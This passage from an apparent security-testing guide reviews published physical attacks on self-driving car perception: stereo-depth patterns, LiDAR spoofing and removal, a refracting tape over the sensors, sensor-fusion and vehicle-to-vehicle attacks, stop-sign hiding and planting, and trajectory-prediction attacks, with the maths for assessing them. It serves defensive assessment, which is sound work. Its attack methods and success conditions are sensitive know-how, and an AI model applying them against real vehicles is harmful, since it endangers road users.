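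The team also tested the attack with a real vehicle at a controlled facility. They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, which made part of the car seem closer than it was, according to University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*. Half a second was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. At ten frames a second that is five frames, so a tracker that waits for three detections in a row would not have filtered it out. The team reproduced the attack at up to 40 km/h, but only in the CARLA simulator. At that speed, a vehicle would have to brake hard at once if a car 20 metres ahead seemed to be 8 metres away.

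Regularly spaced objects, such as the bars of a fence, can cause the same error without an attacker, according to Sara Rampazzi, who led the research. Ordinary safety testing for any car that uses stereo depth should therefore include striped and fenced scenes, however serious the assessor considers the threat of attack.

Other studies disagree about how much simple repetition achieves. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that repeated textures that worked well in digital images performed poorly as physical patches, and that adding regular gaps between them to form stripes made them much stronger. The Florida result suggests that the regular spacing mattered more than the optimised texture. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) is consistent with this. Its method, PatchHunter, searches among structured patterns instead of adjusting individual pixels. In conditions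 such as low light, it made the depth estimate badly wrong for more than 40% of the pixels scored, while pixel-by-pixel attacks had almost no effect.

Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, covered an object's whole surface with a pattern instead of using a patch, so that the object's estimated depth blended into the background. A camera detector might still draw a box around the object, but the car would place it too far away. Tests of stereo systems should therefore record the distance error for each object as well as whether the car detected it.

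### False and missing LiDAR returns

If a LiDAR pulse takes time *τ* to travel out and back, the object is *cτ*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. An echo after 200 nanoseconds means an object 30 metres away, and each nanosecond of error moves the point by 15 centimetres.

A LiDAR sensor may record a point where there is nothing if light from an attacker's laser reaches it while it is waiting for an echo. Enough of these points in roughly the shape of a car can make the detector report one. False pulses can also hide a real car. Many sensors keep only the strongest echo from each pulse and discard anything that seems too close, so a strong false echo that seems too close can replace the true one and then be discarded, leaving a gap in the data where the car should be.

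Most early research used one older sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16, which fires on a predictable schedule. Newer sensors can vary the time between pulses. If the variation is 100 nanoseconds and the attacker can't predict it, the false points scatter over 15 metres of depth and no longer look like a car. Some sensors also use fingerprinting, which gives each pulse a recognisable signature and rejects echoes without it. Firing many beams at once also helps, because a single false pulse then affects all of them and the attacker loses control over individual points.

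Guesmi and Shafique (2024), in *Navigating Threats*, compare nine LiDAR sensors. None of the three from 2016 and 2017 randomises its timing, while five of the six from 2019 to 2021 do. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, measured attacks on nine sensors of both generations. They found that the newer protections made it harder to create a false object, but that a removal attack could still work against randomised timing. Removal needs less precision because the false points don't have to form the shape of a car. Even if they are scattered, the real car's echoes are still missing.

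Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) report the strongest result on a moving car in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance*. Earlier experiments had mostly taken place in controlled settings, so it was unclear whether an attacker could keep a laser on a small sensor on a fast car. The researchers built a system that finds and tracks the sensor and aims the laser automatically. They attacked from as far as 110 metres away and, with a success rate of at least 96%, hid objects from a car travelling at 60 km/h until it was 20 metres from the object. Braking at 7 m/s² from that speed takes 20 metres even with no delay, so a car that detects the object only then can't avoid hitting it. The attack also worked on sensors with fingerprinting, but only when the attacker knew the sensor's scan timing, which is more than a black-box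 attacker has but less than full access.

These results show that newer LiDAR is not immune. They don't give a rate for a particular robotaxi, whose sensor may be newer or of a different design. An assessor should ask the supplier which of the protections the sensor has, whether they are switched on, and whether anyone has measured removal separately from false objects. Testing only false objects is not enough, because these protections handle that attack best.

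Other attacks need no laser. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used ordinary mirrors to redirect the sensor's own beams. A mirror can make an object appear where there is none, or hide whatever it covers by reflecting the light away from the sensor. Randomised timing and fingerprinting should be of little use here, because the echo comes from a genuine pulse.

In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues exploited the gaps in a point cloud. A solid object blocks the laser and leaves an empty "shadow" behind it, and detectors learn to associate these shadows with objects. The researchers caused false detections by creating a shadow without an object, and reported results at distances from 1 to 14 metres. Software that only looks for suspicious extra points would miss this attack because it adds none.

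### A film that shifts the whole view

In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented an attack on sensor optics at VehicleSec, a vehicle-security conference. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, identifies the paper as *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors* and notes that the attacker has to physically stick a special tape over the camera or LiDAR. Netzwoche's *Kameras und Sensoren in autonomen Fahrzeugen bieten Angriffsfläche* (2026) describes what appears to be the same research, at the Technical University of Munich. The tape bends incoming light by 20 degrees, so objects appear shifted to the left or right.

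The error grows with distance. An object *d* metres away appears shifted sideways by about *d* × tan 20°, which is 3.6 metres at 10 metres and 10.9 metres at 30. A traffic lane is about 3.5 metres wide, so a car directly ahead could seem to be in the next lane. Netzwoche lists driving into oncoming traffic as a possible result.

The detector still finds every object and labels it correctly, so a test that counted only missed and false detections would give a perfect score. Training a more robust detector would not fix the problem. To detect the error, the tester has to compare each object's estimated position with its surveyed position. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model, only a minute or so alone with the car, which is easier to get with a parked robotaxi than with a car in a locked garage.

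Neither account gives a success rate, test distance or driving speed, and neither describes a moving car. The finding establishes a mechanism, but it is not evidence that a car on the road would leave its lane. A uniform shift of 20 degrees would put lane lines, kerbs and mapped landmarks in the wrong places, so the car would have several ways to detect it. The researchers are working on cars that detect the manipulation themselves and then stop safely or warn of a faulty sensor before setting off.

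### Whether several sensors protect one another

A car with several sensors may still be fooled, because an attacker can choose a method that affects both cameras and LiDAR. Sensor fusion is the usual answer to attacks on one sensor. According to Guesmi and Shafique, it assumes that at least one sensor will provide reliable information under most conditions. That assumption is reasonable for fog or glare, which affect cameras and LiDAR differently.

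Even if the sensors fail independently, the protection depends on how the software combines them. Suppose an attack fools the camera in 50% of encounters and the LiDAR in 20%.

| Rule for reporting an object | Hiding a real object succeeds | Making a false object appear succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor detects it | 10% | 60% |
| Both sensors detect it | 60% | 10% |

Accepting an object when either sensor detects it protects well against hiding, because the attacker must fool both sensors, but it lets through a false object from either one. Requiring both sensors to detect the object makes false objects harder to insert, but an attacker can hide a real one by fooling a single sensor. Many current systems combine the sensors with a neural network, which follows neither rule exactly. The network may rely heavily on one sensor for some objects and on the other for others, so the tester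 has to measure how much it relies on each.

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) showed that one object can evade both sensors' detectors at once. Changing an object's 3D shape alters both the camera image and the LiDAR point cloud, so the researchers optimised the shapes of objects such as a traffic cone to hide them from both detectors. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against fusion software from open-source driving systems, given white-box knowledge of that software. The researchers also 3D-printed the objects and recorded them with real cameras and LiDAR. In simulations of a complete driving system approaching one of the objects, the vehicle hit it in every run.

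This result disproves the general claim that an attacker can't fool both sensors at once. It is weaker evidence about current robotaxis because the attacker knew the models, the software is now more than five years old, and the crashes happened in a simulator. The attack also made a new object undetectable, which is easier than hiding a car already on the road because the attacker controls the object's whole shape.

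Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that existing LiDAR attacks, which had fooled LiDAR-only perception, did not disrupt camera-LiDAR fusion. The fusion software rejected a false car in the point cloud because it had no counterpart in the image. They then designed an attack that avoids this mismatch. A bounding box in a camera image shows an object's direction well but its distance poorly, so the object could be anywhere in a widening cone, called a frustum, that extends out from the camera. The attacker adds false LiDAR points inside the cone of a real car, nearer or farther than the car itself. Data from both sensors then indicate a car in that direction, and the software places it at the wrong distance. All eight perception algorithms they tested were vulnerable, including those that used fusion, and the attacker didn't need to know the models' internals. The tests used recorded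 data and simulation.

Later work suggests that the sensors do not protect one another equally. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) considered an attacker who controls only one sensor's data. Attacks through the camera had limited effect on a car with several sensors, but the study identified LiDAR security as critical to the whole system. This fits the frustum result, since the fusion software took its distances from the LiDAR. A team that protects the camera and relies on the LiDAR to catch what gets through may therefore be protecting the wrong sensor.

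Sensor fusion that includes radar can also be attacked. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2024) attacked LiDAR, camera and radar together. Using a real test vehicle, the researchers kept a target car hidden with only two small objects. Unlike the 2021 attack, this one hid an actual car. However, the result covers only one research system, and a production car might do better if it had more sensors around its body, viewing the objects from different angles.

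The studies support fusion as a way to make attacks harder, particularly those through the camera alone. They do not support a safety argument that multiplies the failure rates of separate sensors, which assumes an attacker must defeat each sensor independently. To measure how well fusion protects the ego vehicle, the tester should attack one sensor at a time, then the most plausible combinations, and record each sensor's own detections alongside the fused result. If the camera alone still detects a car but the fused output omits it, the fusion step has discarded a correct detection. The tester should also delay one sensor's data slightly, because fusion depends on readings taken at the same moment, and someone with access to the car's internal network could disrupt that timing without touching the sensors.

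### False data from other vehicles

Some experimental systems let cars share what they sense, so that one car can learn about a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry from another with a better view. The cars may share raw sensor data, numerical features from partway through a neural network, or a finished list of objects. An attacker who controls one participating car can send false data, and a digital signature will not stop this, because it proves who sent the data but not that they are true. In *From Threat to Trust*, Wang, Muller and colleagues (2025) attacked systems that share features and use an attention mechanism, which gives more weight to the data that seem most relevant. In tests on perception models, not on cars in traffic, they removed chosen objects from the receiving car's perception with a 99% success rate, while changing the shared data by less than 1% and without knowing anything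 about the other uncompromised cars. An uncompromised car can also spread an error, as in Shuvo and Hossain's simulation, where cars fooled by a pattern sent false emergency messages to others on the network. An assessor should find out whether the car accepts data from other vehicles, in which of the three forms, and whether its planner will act on an object, or the absence of one, that the car's own sensors contradict.

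## Checking whether a detection error changes what the car does

A perception test measures how often a detector misses an object at each distance. To find out whether those misses change where the car stops, the tester has to follow them through the tracker, the planner and the brakes. If one stage removes the error, the tester needs to know which one, because it may fail to do so at a higher speed or against an attack designed to get past it.

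The tester repeats the ego vehicle's approach to the stop sign many times, in simulation or on a closed track, and logs each stage separately.

| Stage | What to log | When the error goes no further |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Every detection and miss, with the distance to the sign | The misses fall only where the car is too far away or too close for them to matter |
| Tracker | When the sign enters and leaves the list of tracked objects | The sign stays on the list through the missed frames |
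| Map and memory | Whether the car had already stored the sign | The planner gets the sign from storage |
| Planner | Where the car decides to stop | The decision comes early enough to brake |
| Brakes | Deceleration and final position | The car halts before the line |

### How close is too late

A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *b* needs a distance of *v*²/2*b* to stop. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s) with firm braking of 6 m/s², that distance is 13.4²/12, or about 15 metres. If the car first detects the sign 10 metres away, it will cross the line even if the detector finds the sign in every remaining frame. The misses that matter are therefore those that happen while the car is still more than 15 metres away.

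Some planners, however, might release the brakes if the sign drops off the tracked list halfway through the stop, and for those a late miss matters too. A tester can check for this by deleting the sign from the list while the car is braking.

| Speed | Firm braking, 6 m/s² | Gentle braking, 3.4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m |

These distances leave out the time before the brakes act. A tracker that waits for four detections at 20 frames a second adds a delay of up to 0.2 seconds, or 2.7 metres at 30 mph, and the planner and brake hardware add more. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 mph and first detects the sign less than about 18 metres away, the detection probably comes too late. A car that normally brakes gently needs to detect the sign much earlier, which makes it easier to attack unless its planner can brake harder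 when it detects the sign late.

### How many misses in a row

The tracker determines whether missed detections affect the planner. Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, starts tracking an object after four consecutive detections and drops it after six consecutive misses, according to *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*. If the detector misses a sign in a share *q* of frames, and misses are independent across frames, the chance that any given six frames are all misses is *q*⁶. This chance is one in a million at a 10% miss rate and 89% at a 98% miss rate.

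| Miss rate per frame | Six misses in a row (tracker drops the sign) | Four detections in a row (tracker picks it up) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0001% | 66% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 90% | 53% | 0.01% |
| 98% | 89% | 0.00002% |

If an attack hid the sign in half of all frames, the tracker would usually keep a sign it had already found. At 98%, it would usually lose the sign. The outcome changes somewhere between those rates, so a small improvement in either the attack or the detector can make a large difference to what the car does.

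Successive frames are not independent under attack, however, so misses probably come in clusters. In the extreme case where six neighbouring frames always have the same outcome, a 10% miss rate produces six misses in a row 10% of the time, compared with once in a million if the frames were independent. Testers should record each frame's result and report the longest run of misses at each distance alongside the average miss rate.

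### Five attacks that never made the car run the sign

The 2023 study was the first to test published stop-sign attacks this way. It came from the group at the University of California, Irvine, that later tested commercial cars. The researchers paired three methods for hiding a stop sign, RP₂, SIB and FTE, with four detectors. None of the methods had public code, so the team rebuilt RP₂ and FTE from the papers and printed SIB signs from images that its authors supplied.

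They then measured the attacks outdoors and simulated the rest of the car. They put each printed sign at the roadside on a sunny day and filmed it with a phone from 45 metres down to 4, in nine distance bands with at least 400 frames in each. They ran the detectors on this footage to get a detection rate for each band. In the SVL driving simulator, they used the stop sign's true position as the detector's output and randomly deleted it to match the detection rate measured at that distance. The simulated car also used a standard tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner, and conventional speed and steering controllers. Each test had ten runs from different starting positions, and a run counted as a violation if the car passed the stop line.

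| Attack and detector | Average share of frames in which the detector missed the sign |
|---|---|
| RP₂ on YOLO v2 | 71.2% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 53.3% |
| SIB on YOLO v3 | 53.1% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 41.0% |
| SIB on Faster R-CNN | 5.2% |

None of the five pairings caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph in cases where the car stopped reliably for an unaltered sign. Under the SIB attack on YOLO v3, for example, the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, just before a car at 30 mph has to brake. With only about 10% of frames missed, the tracker almost never drops the sign.

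The highest figure in the table is also misleading. YOLO v2 never detected a clean sign beyond 20 metres, yet the average counts all those distant frames as successes for the attacker. Applying the same average to the study's clean-sign results gives a miss rate of 66.4%, so the RP₂ pattern added only about five percentage points. In the 10 to 15 metre band, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. An assessor who reads "71% attack success" in a paper needs the clean-sign miss rate to interpret it.

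### The same attacks, redesigned around the car

The researchers then changed the attacks to account for the car, concentrating on the distances at which a detection could still affect the stop and on how large the sign appears to a moving camera. The modified attacks, which they call SysAdv, raised violation rates by about 70 percentage points on average.

| Redesigned attack | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
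|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ on YOLO v2 | 100% | – | – |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The original attacks scored 0% in all six of these combinations. The study left out the blank combinations because the car did not always stop for a clean sign in those cases.

FTE on YOLO v5 at 35 mph shows why the distance at which the detector misses the sign matters. The car needs about 20 metres to stop, and between 20 and 35 metres the detector missed the sign in about 98% of frames. Averaged over all distances, FTE's miss rate was only 62.3%, so a ranking by average miss rate would have placed it below the original RP₂ attack, which had a rate of 71.2% but caused no violations.

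With only ten runs per combination, the percentages are rough. A combination with no violations in ten runs could still have a true violation rate as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). But the jump from none in ten to ten in ten is too large to be chance.

Tracker and brake settings also affected the results. The team tested FTE on YOLO v5 at 35 mph with three tracker settings and two braking rates. The redesigned attack caused violations in about 98% of runs overall. Even a tracker that kept a lost object for 40 frames gave no protection under firm braking, probably because the detector found the sign too rarely for the tracker to start following it. The original attack caused no violations under firm braking, but under gentler braking (3.4 m/s²) it caused them in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's, another open-source system.

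The study's table lacks a needed baseline for the gentle-braking figures. At 3.4 m/s², the car needs 36 metres to stop from 35 mph, and at 30 to 35 metres YOLO v5 detected even a clean sign in only 52% of frames. Some of those violations may therefore have occurred because the detector's range was too short for the speed.

The finding that ordinary attacks have no effect also doesn't extend to every kind of object. In tests of an older T-shirt pattern for hiding pedestrians, the original version led to simulated collisions in about 47% of runs, and the redesigned one in 82%. Here the researchers added the pattern to recorded video digitally, and again gave no collision rate for a pedestrian without it. Still, a safety argument that trackers neutralise hiding attacks would need separate evidence for pedestrians.

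All of these attacks were white-box, and their feasibility against real driving systems remained unclear, according to the study. Another weakness is that the simulator deletes detections at random, which assumes that misses are independent. If real misses cluster, the weak original attacks might sometimes produce the long run of misses they need. The strong redesigned attacks might do slightly worse, since the few remaining detections would also cluster and could give the tracker four in a row. A tester can avoid this problem by replaying the recorded sequence of detections and misses.

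### Cars that remember signs

The tests of four commercial cars by Wang and colleagues are the best check on what happens outside a simulator. They used the RP₂, SIB and FTE attacks on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Only two of the 30 combinations of attack and car function worked, an overall success rate of 6.67%. Published success rates did not predict which attacks would work on the cars. FTE failed every time despite having the highest published rate against unfamiliar models (89.8%), while one version of RP₂, which had the lowest (18.9%), fooled one car's stop-sign function in all three runs.

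The researchers found that three of the cars keep signs in memory, which they call spatial memorisation. A sign was still stored after 60 seconds, whereas a tracker typically drops an object within three seconds.

To estimate the effect of this memory without buying cars, the team derived two measures from ordinary detection tests. SysHA estimates the success of hiding attacks, and SysAA estimates the success of appearing attacks, which plant a false sign. Suppose the detector finds a clean sign from *d* metres away, and the car travels at speed *v* and needs *t* seconds of detection to memorise a sign. The car covers *vt* metres in that time, so it has *m* = *d*/(*vt*) chances to memorise the sign as it approaches. Both measures apply the earlier calculation for hiding and planting signs, again treating the chances as independent, but let the success rate vary with distance.

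Testers usually measure success in a few distance bands. With *n* bands of equal length and a success rate *f*ᵢ in band *i*, each band contains *m*/*n* chances, and the two measures are

SysHA = *f*₁^(*m*/*n*) × *f*₂^(*m*/*n*) × … × *f*ₙ^(*m*/*n*).

SysAA = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)^(*m*/*n*) × (1 − *f*₂)^(*m*/*n*) × … × (1 − *f*ₙ)^(*m*/*n*).

With five bands, one chance in each and a 50% success rate throughout, hiding an object has a probability of 0.5⁵, about 3%, because it must succeed in every band. Planting one needs to succeed in only one band, so its probability is 1 − 0.5⁵, about 97%. The usual average over frames would be 50% for both.

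The researchers used the two measures to rescore the older attacks on the detectors they were built for, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorisation times of up to one second.

| Hiding attack | Average over frames | SysHA |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ on YOLO v2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB on YOLO v3 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Against six detectors that the attacks were not built for, the average fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. That is still nearly double the 6.67% measured on the cars, so memory may explain much of the gap between the papers' results and the cars' results, but probably not all of it. SIB's hiding attack looked stronger than its appearing attack by frame averages, but weaker when memory was included. With memory, the appearing attack scored 87.6% on the detector it was built for and 64.2% on the others, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for the hiding attack.

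The formula also shows how much the 5 mph test speed could have helped the cars. Suppose an attack hides a sign 90% of the time over 30 metres and the car needs half a second to memorise it. At 30 mph, the car has about 4.5 chances to memorise the sign, and the attack works on 62% of approaches. At 5 mph, it has about 27 chances, and the attack works on 6%. An attack's failure at 5 mph is therefore weak evidence that it would fail at 30 mph.

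The researchers also tested each combination only three times. Three runs with each of 14 signs took over two hours per car, and they say thirty runs would have taken at least ten hours, during which the daylight would have changed completely. They could not inspect the cars' internal systems, so they don't know why one car was vulnerable, or why only in its stop-sign function.

A more serious problem with using SysHA to assess a driverless car is that Wang and colleagues counted a hiding attack as a failure if the dashboard showed the stop sign at any time before the car passed it. A detection at 7 metres would count, but a car at 30 mph can't stop in that distance. In the rescored results, YOLO v3 missed the SIB sign in 99.2% of frames at 15 to 20 metres and in all frames from 20 to 30 metres, and most of its detections came closer than 15 metres. With one chance to memorise the sign in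 each 5-metre band, the product of the miss rates is 39% over all six bands, but 99% over the three bands beyond 15 metres, where a detection would still let the car stop. For a driverless car, the product should cover only distances greater than the stopping distance.

Those SIB results also conflict with the 2023 study, in which the same method caused misses on the same type of detector in only about 10% of frames at 15 to 20 metres. The 2023 study used images from the attack's authors. For the later study, the team reproduced the attack themselves, and their version was stronger than the original paper had reported. A single failed reproduction is therefore weak evidence that a method is harmless.

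### False signs in moving cars

Later tests on real cars gave some support to the prediction that planted signs are the easier attack. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced DiffSign, which uses an image generator to make posters that a detector classifies as a traffic sign but most people would not mistake for one. The researchers drove two commercial vehicles past the posters ten times per scenario, moving each car away between runs to clear its memory. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h speed limit or a false "children crossing" sign in 97% of runs, although the attacker had no access to their models. As in the earlier tests, a run counted as a success if the sign appeared on a display, so the result doesn't show that either car would have slowed down.

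The researchers tested braking in a closed-loop simulation with false stop signs. The car stopped for the DiffSign poster in all ten runs. It never stopped for three older kinds of false sign, because its detector recognised them only at short range. In a separate outdoor comparison, the SIB sign, one of the older kinds, worked from about 15 metres and DiffSign from 30.

Under SysAA, a false sign succeeds as soon as the car memorises it, even if the sign is only 5 metres away, but in the simulation a late false detection had no effect on the car. The same distance calculation therefore applies to both kinds of attack. However, a different planner might brake as hard as it can for a late false sign, which could be worse than an early, gentle stop, so the test should record peak deceleration as well as whether the car stopped.

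### Closed-loop and hardware tests since 2025

Newer studies have repeated the stop-sign test and recorded the outcomes in more detail. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced a defence for detectors and tested it against a SysAdv pattern in the CARLA simulator. The researchers recorded the car's distance to the line and classed each result as a safe stop before the line, a marginal stop on or slightly beyond it, or a missed stop. The simulated car began to stop after three detections within a short time, two of them consecutive. Without an attack, it stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. Under attack, the undefended car's results worsened rapidly as its speed rose. At 40 km/h it missed more than half its stops, even when the researchers matched the pattern's brightness more closely to the surroundings, which weakened the attack somewhat.

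They also printed a SysAdv pattern and filmed it from a car on a private road. The pattern had no effect between 20 and 12 metres, where the camera could not record its detail. It hid the sign in 78% of frames from 12 to 8 metres and in every frame from 8 to 4. A car at 40 km/h needs about 10 metres to stop with firm braking. In the 8 metres before the pattern took effect, a camera recording 20 frames a second would capture about 14 images of a readable sign, easily enough to trigger the stop. The printed pattern would therefore probably not have made this car miss its stop, although the same attack design succeeded in the simulator. Camera resolution and field of view determine where an attack starts to work, so its effect at each distance has to be measured with the ego vehicle's own camera.

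Small robot cars let researchers run closed-loop tests without risk to anyone. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) attacked a camera-only model that steers a small wheeled robot along a track. They tested each attack in ten runs, each with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack. The average deviation on the robot's own steering scale was 0.018 in normal driving, 0.27 with false lane lines from a projector, and 0.42 with repeated small changes to the camera image.

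That second attack also cut the frame rate by 68.5%, because the robot's computer had to calculate the changes. An attacker who printed a pattern in advance would not slow the software down. Deliberately delaying the camera frames cut the frame rate by about 75%, but steering deviation reached only 0.067. That may be because the robot was moving at 1 to 2 metres per second. A vehicle braking at 6 m/s² from 2 metres per second stops in 33 centimetres, so outdated images have little effect. At 30 mph, the same delay could leave a car no margin before the stop line.

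Nguyen and colleagues state that they did not measure lane departures or collisions, and that their results may not apply to larger vehicles with several sensors. Their experiments are useful for finding delays and overloads that might not appear in a simulator, but they can't be used to estimate a violation rate for a full-size car.

Testing on a full-size car doesn't guarantee a system-level result either. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran attacked path-planning models live on an Audi Q8 at three junctions. They altered the numbers that describe the car's own motion, the lane and nearby road users, assuming an attacker had already got past perception. The predicted final position was wrong by up to about 8 metres. For safety, the researchers didn't connect the predictions to the car's controls, so a bad path never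 changed where the car went or what its sensors recorded next. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the car would have crashed.

*METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform, built on CARLA, that is intended to connect these kinds of test. The tester first runs only the driving software in simulation, then adds the real computing hardware, and finally links the simulation to a physical vehicle. The platform includes 23 attacks that alter sensor data and 10 that alter the appearance of objects, and it works with Apollo, OpenPilot and several commercial cars, including Tesla and Xiaomi models. It can record when a human driver takes over, which matters for a Level 2 system. The short paper contains no attack results, so an assessor would have to check that the platform reproduces the behaviour of the car being tested before relying on it.

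Stop-line violations are one of several outcomes to count in a closed-loop test. *AD$^2$* also lists collisions, red lights run, time spent outside the lane, and being blocked for more than 180 seconds. The last measure would show when an attack immobilises the car.

### What the simulator leaves out

The 2023 simulation had no image of the attacked sign, only a probability of detecting it, so it could not show what happens when the car pitches forward under braking, the image blurs, or a small change in steering alters the viewing angle. Simulators that render the pattern handle viewing angle better, but they depend on a model of the camera, and the *AdROD* results show how far a printed pattern can differ from a simulated one. Mohan and colleagues add that recorded driving data contain inconsistent labels and timing problems that simulators leave out, and that these affect how robust a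 model is. The stop-sign simulations also had no map entry for the sign.

As a practical compromise, testers can film the altered and clean signs on a closed track, using the ego vehicle's own camera at the speeds it will drive. They can then replay the recorded detections and misses in order through the vehicle's real tracker and planner in simulation, varying the braking rate, delay and starting position over thousands of runs. To check the simulated stopping points, they can drive a few complete approaches on the track, including those that the simulation puts closest to the line.

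## Testing trajectory prediction against hostile drivers

A driver alongside the ego vehicle can make its predictor forecast a lane change while staying in lane, by drifting and changing speed slightly in a pattern worked out in advance. The ego vehicle's perception and tracking work correctly throughout, so testing only those stages would miss the attack.

*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first attack of this kind that accounted for real-world driving limits. Later studies have mostly extended or corrected its method.

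### The objective and the limits

The attacker makes small changes to the neighbour's recent positions so that the forecast goes wrong in a chosen direction. Over *n* forecast steps, let *p*ₖ be the predicted position at step *k*, *s*ₖ the true position, and *r*ₖ an arrow one metre long pointing to the neighbour's left. The average leftward deviation is

*D* = [(*p*₁ − *s*₁) · *r*₁ + … + (*p*ₙ − *s*ₙ) · *r*ₙ] / *n*.

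The dot product keeps only the leftward part of each error and counts errors to the right as negative. Pointing the arrow right, forwards or backwards instead gives the objective for a false right lane change, false acceleration or false braking, respectively. Zhang and colleagues also attacked ADE and FDE, which ignore direction, making six objectives in all.

The researchers treated an average deviation of more than 1.85 metres, half a lane, as likely to change the ego vehicle's decisions. A forecast that is 0.4, 1.5 and 3.7 metres too far left at three successive steps deviates by 1.87 metres on average but ends a full lane away from the true position.

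Limits on motion and position keep the altered path looking like normal driving. Speed, acceleration and the rate at which acceleration changes must stay within three standard deviations of their averages in the dataset. No point on the path may move by more than 1 metre, because a car 1.7 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 1 metre to spare on each side. If a change breaks any of these limits, the software shrinks the whole change until it meets them all.

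### Searching with and without gradients

An attacker with white-box access can use the same gradient-guided search as against an image classifier, adjusting past positions instead of pixels. Without access to the model's internals, the attacker can use particle swarm optimisation, which tries a group of candidate paths, compares the resulting forecasts, and moves the group towards the paths that work best for the attack.

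On Apolloscape, a dataset of recorded city traffic, the attack that used the predictor's gradients and the one that only queried the predictor did about equally well. A path of six positions has only twelve numbers to adjust, compared with hundreds of thousands in a camera image, so gradients help the attacker less. Keeping a predictor's internals secret therefore gives little protection if an attacker can query it.

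The black-box attacker still needs to see the forecasts, which a passing car doesn't display. The attacker can instead develop the path on a surrogate model. When Zhang and colleagues transferred paths between models, about 90% increased the prediction error, but often by much less than on the original model. Paths built on either of two simpler models caused only about 16% as much error on a third, Trajectron++, as on the model they were built for. An assessor should report both how often transferred paths increase the error and by how much.

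### What the 2022 tests found

Zhang and colleagues tested three open-source predictors, FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++, on each of three datasets: Apolloscape and nuScenes, which cover city traffic, and NGSIM, which covers highway traffic. They also tested a version of Trajectron++ with map input on nuScenes, for a total of ten combinations. They used 100 scenarios from each dataset.

White-box attacks on a single forecast raised average displacement error (ADE) by 167% and final displacement error (FDE) by 150% on average. The forecast deviated by an average of 2.03 metres sideways and 3.84 metres forwards or backwards, and 62.2% of attacks caused a deviation of more than half a lane's width. That share appears to include deviations along the road, which wouldn't move the neighbouring vehicle's predicted path into another lane.

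The averages don't show how much the models differed. On Apolloscape, Trajectron++ had the lowest normal ADE of the three models, 1.31 metres, but under attack it rose to 7.11 metres. FQA's ADE rose less, from 2.37 to 5.64 metres, probably because FQA relies mainly on the last two positions and largely ignores changes to earlier ones. Normal accuracy therefore didn't indicate which of these two models was more robust.

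A planner receives a new forecast several times a second, so one bad forecast may have little effect. The researchers therefore looked for single paths that would mislead every forecast over three seconds. This is harder because the same positions have to mislead several forecasts at once.

| Attack on Apolloscape | Increase in ADE | Increase in FDE | Average sideways deviation | Deviations above 1.85 m |
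|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast, 1 m limit | 239% | 206% | 2.49 m | 53.6% |
| One forecast, 0.2 m limit | 86% | 80% | 1.31 m | 27% |
| Every forecast for 3 seconds, 1 m limit | 142% | 127% | 0.95 m | 22% |

Sustaining the attack thus reduced the share above half a lane from 53.6% to 22%. The 62.2% figure covers all three datasets, so it isn't directly comparable with the 22%.

An attacker must also choose the path before knowing exactly what the surrounding traffic will do. In 75 scenarios, Zhang and colleagues calculated the path using forecasts of other road users' movements instead of their true movements. The attack kept 95% of its effect, since the forecast under attack depended mostly on the attacker's own motion.

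### From a false lane change to a hard brake

In the main case study, the other car drove alongside the ego vehicle and stayed in its lane. Before the attack, GRIP++'s forecast was off by 0.18 metres sideways. With changes of at most 0.5 metres over three seconds, the average leftward deviation rose to 1.27 metres, and the forecast path crossed the ego vehicle's. Under Apollo's planning rules, the ego vehicle would have to brake at 12 m/s² to stay behind the crossing point. After the researchers retrained the predictor with the defences described below, the deviation fell to 0.91 metres and the required braking to 6 m/s².

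The 12 m/s² figure is the braking the plan demanded, which most cars can't achieve even on dry asphalt. Even 6 m/s² is firm braking, and a driver following closely might not stop in time. The 1.27-metre deviation was well below the half-lane threshold, so testers should check whether the forecast crosses the ego vehicle's path. A smaller error towards the ego vehicle can matter more than a larger one away from it.

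In a simulator, the team also misled Apollo 6.0's predictor into forecasting a false lane change, which made the ego vehicle brake. The demonstration shows that misleading the predictor can change how a complete driving system behaves, but not how often this happens.

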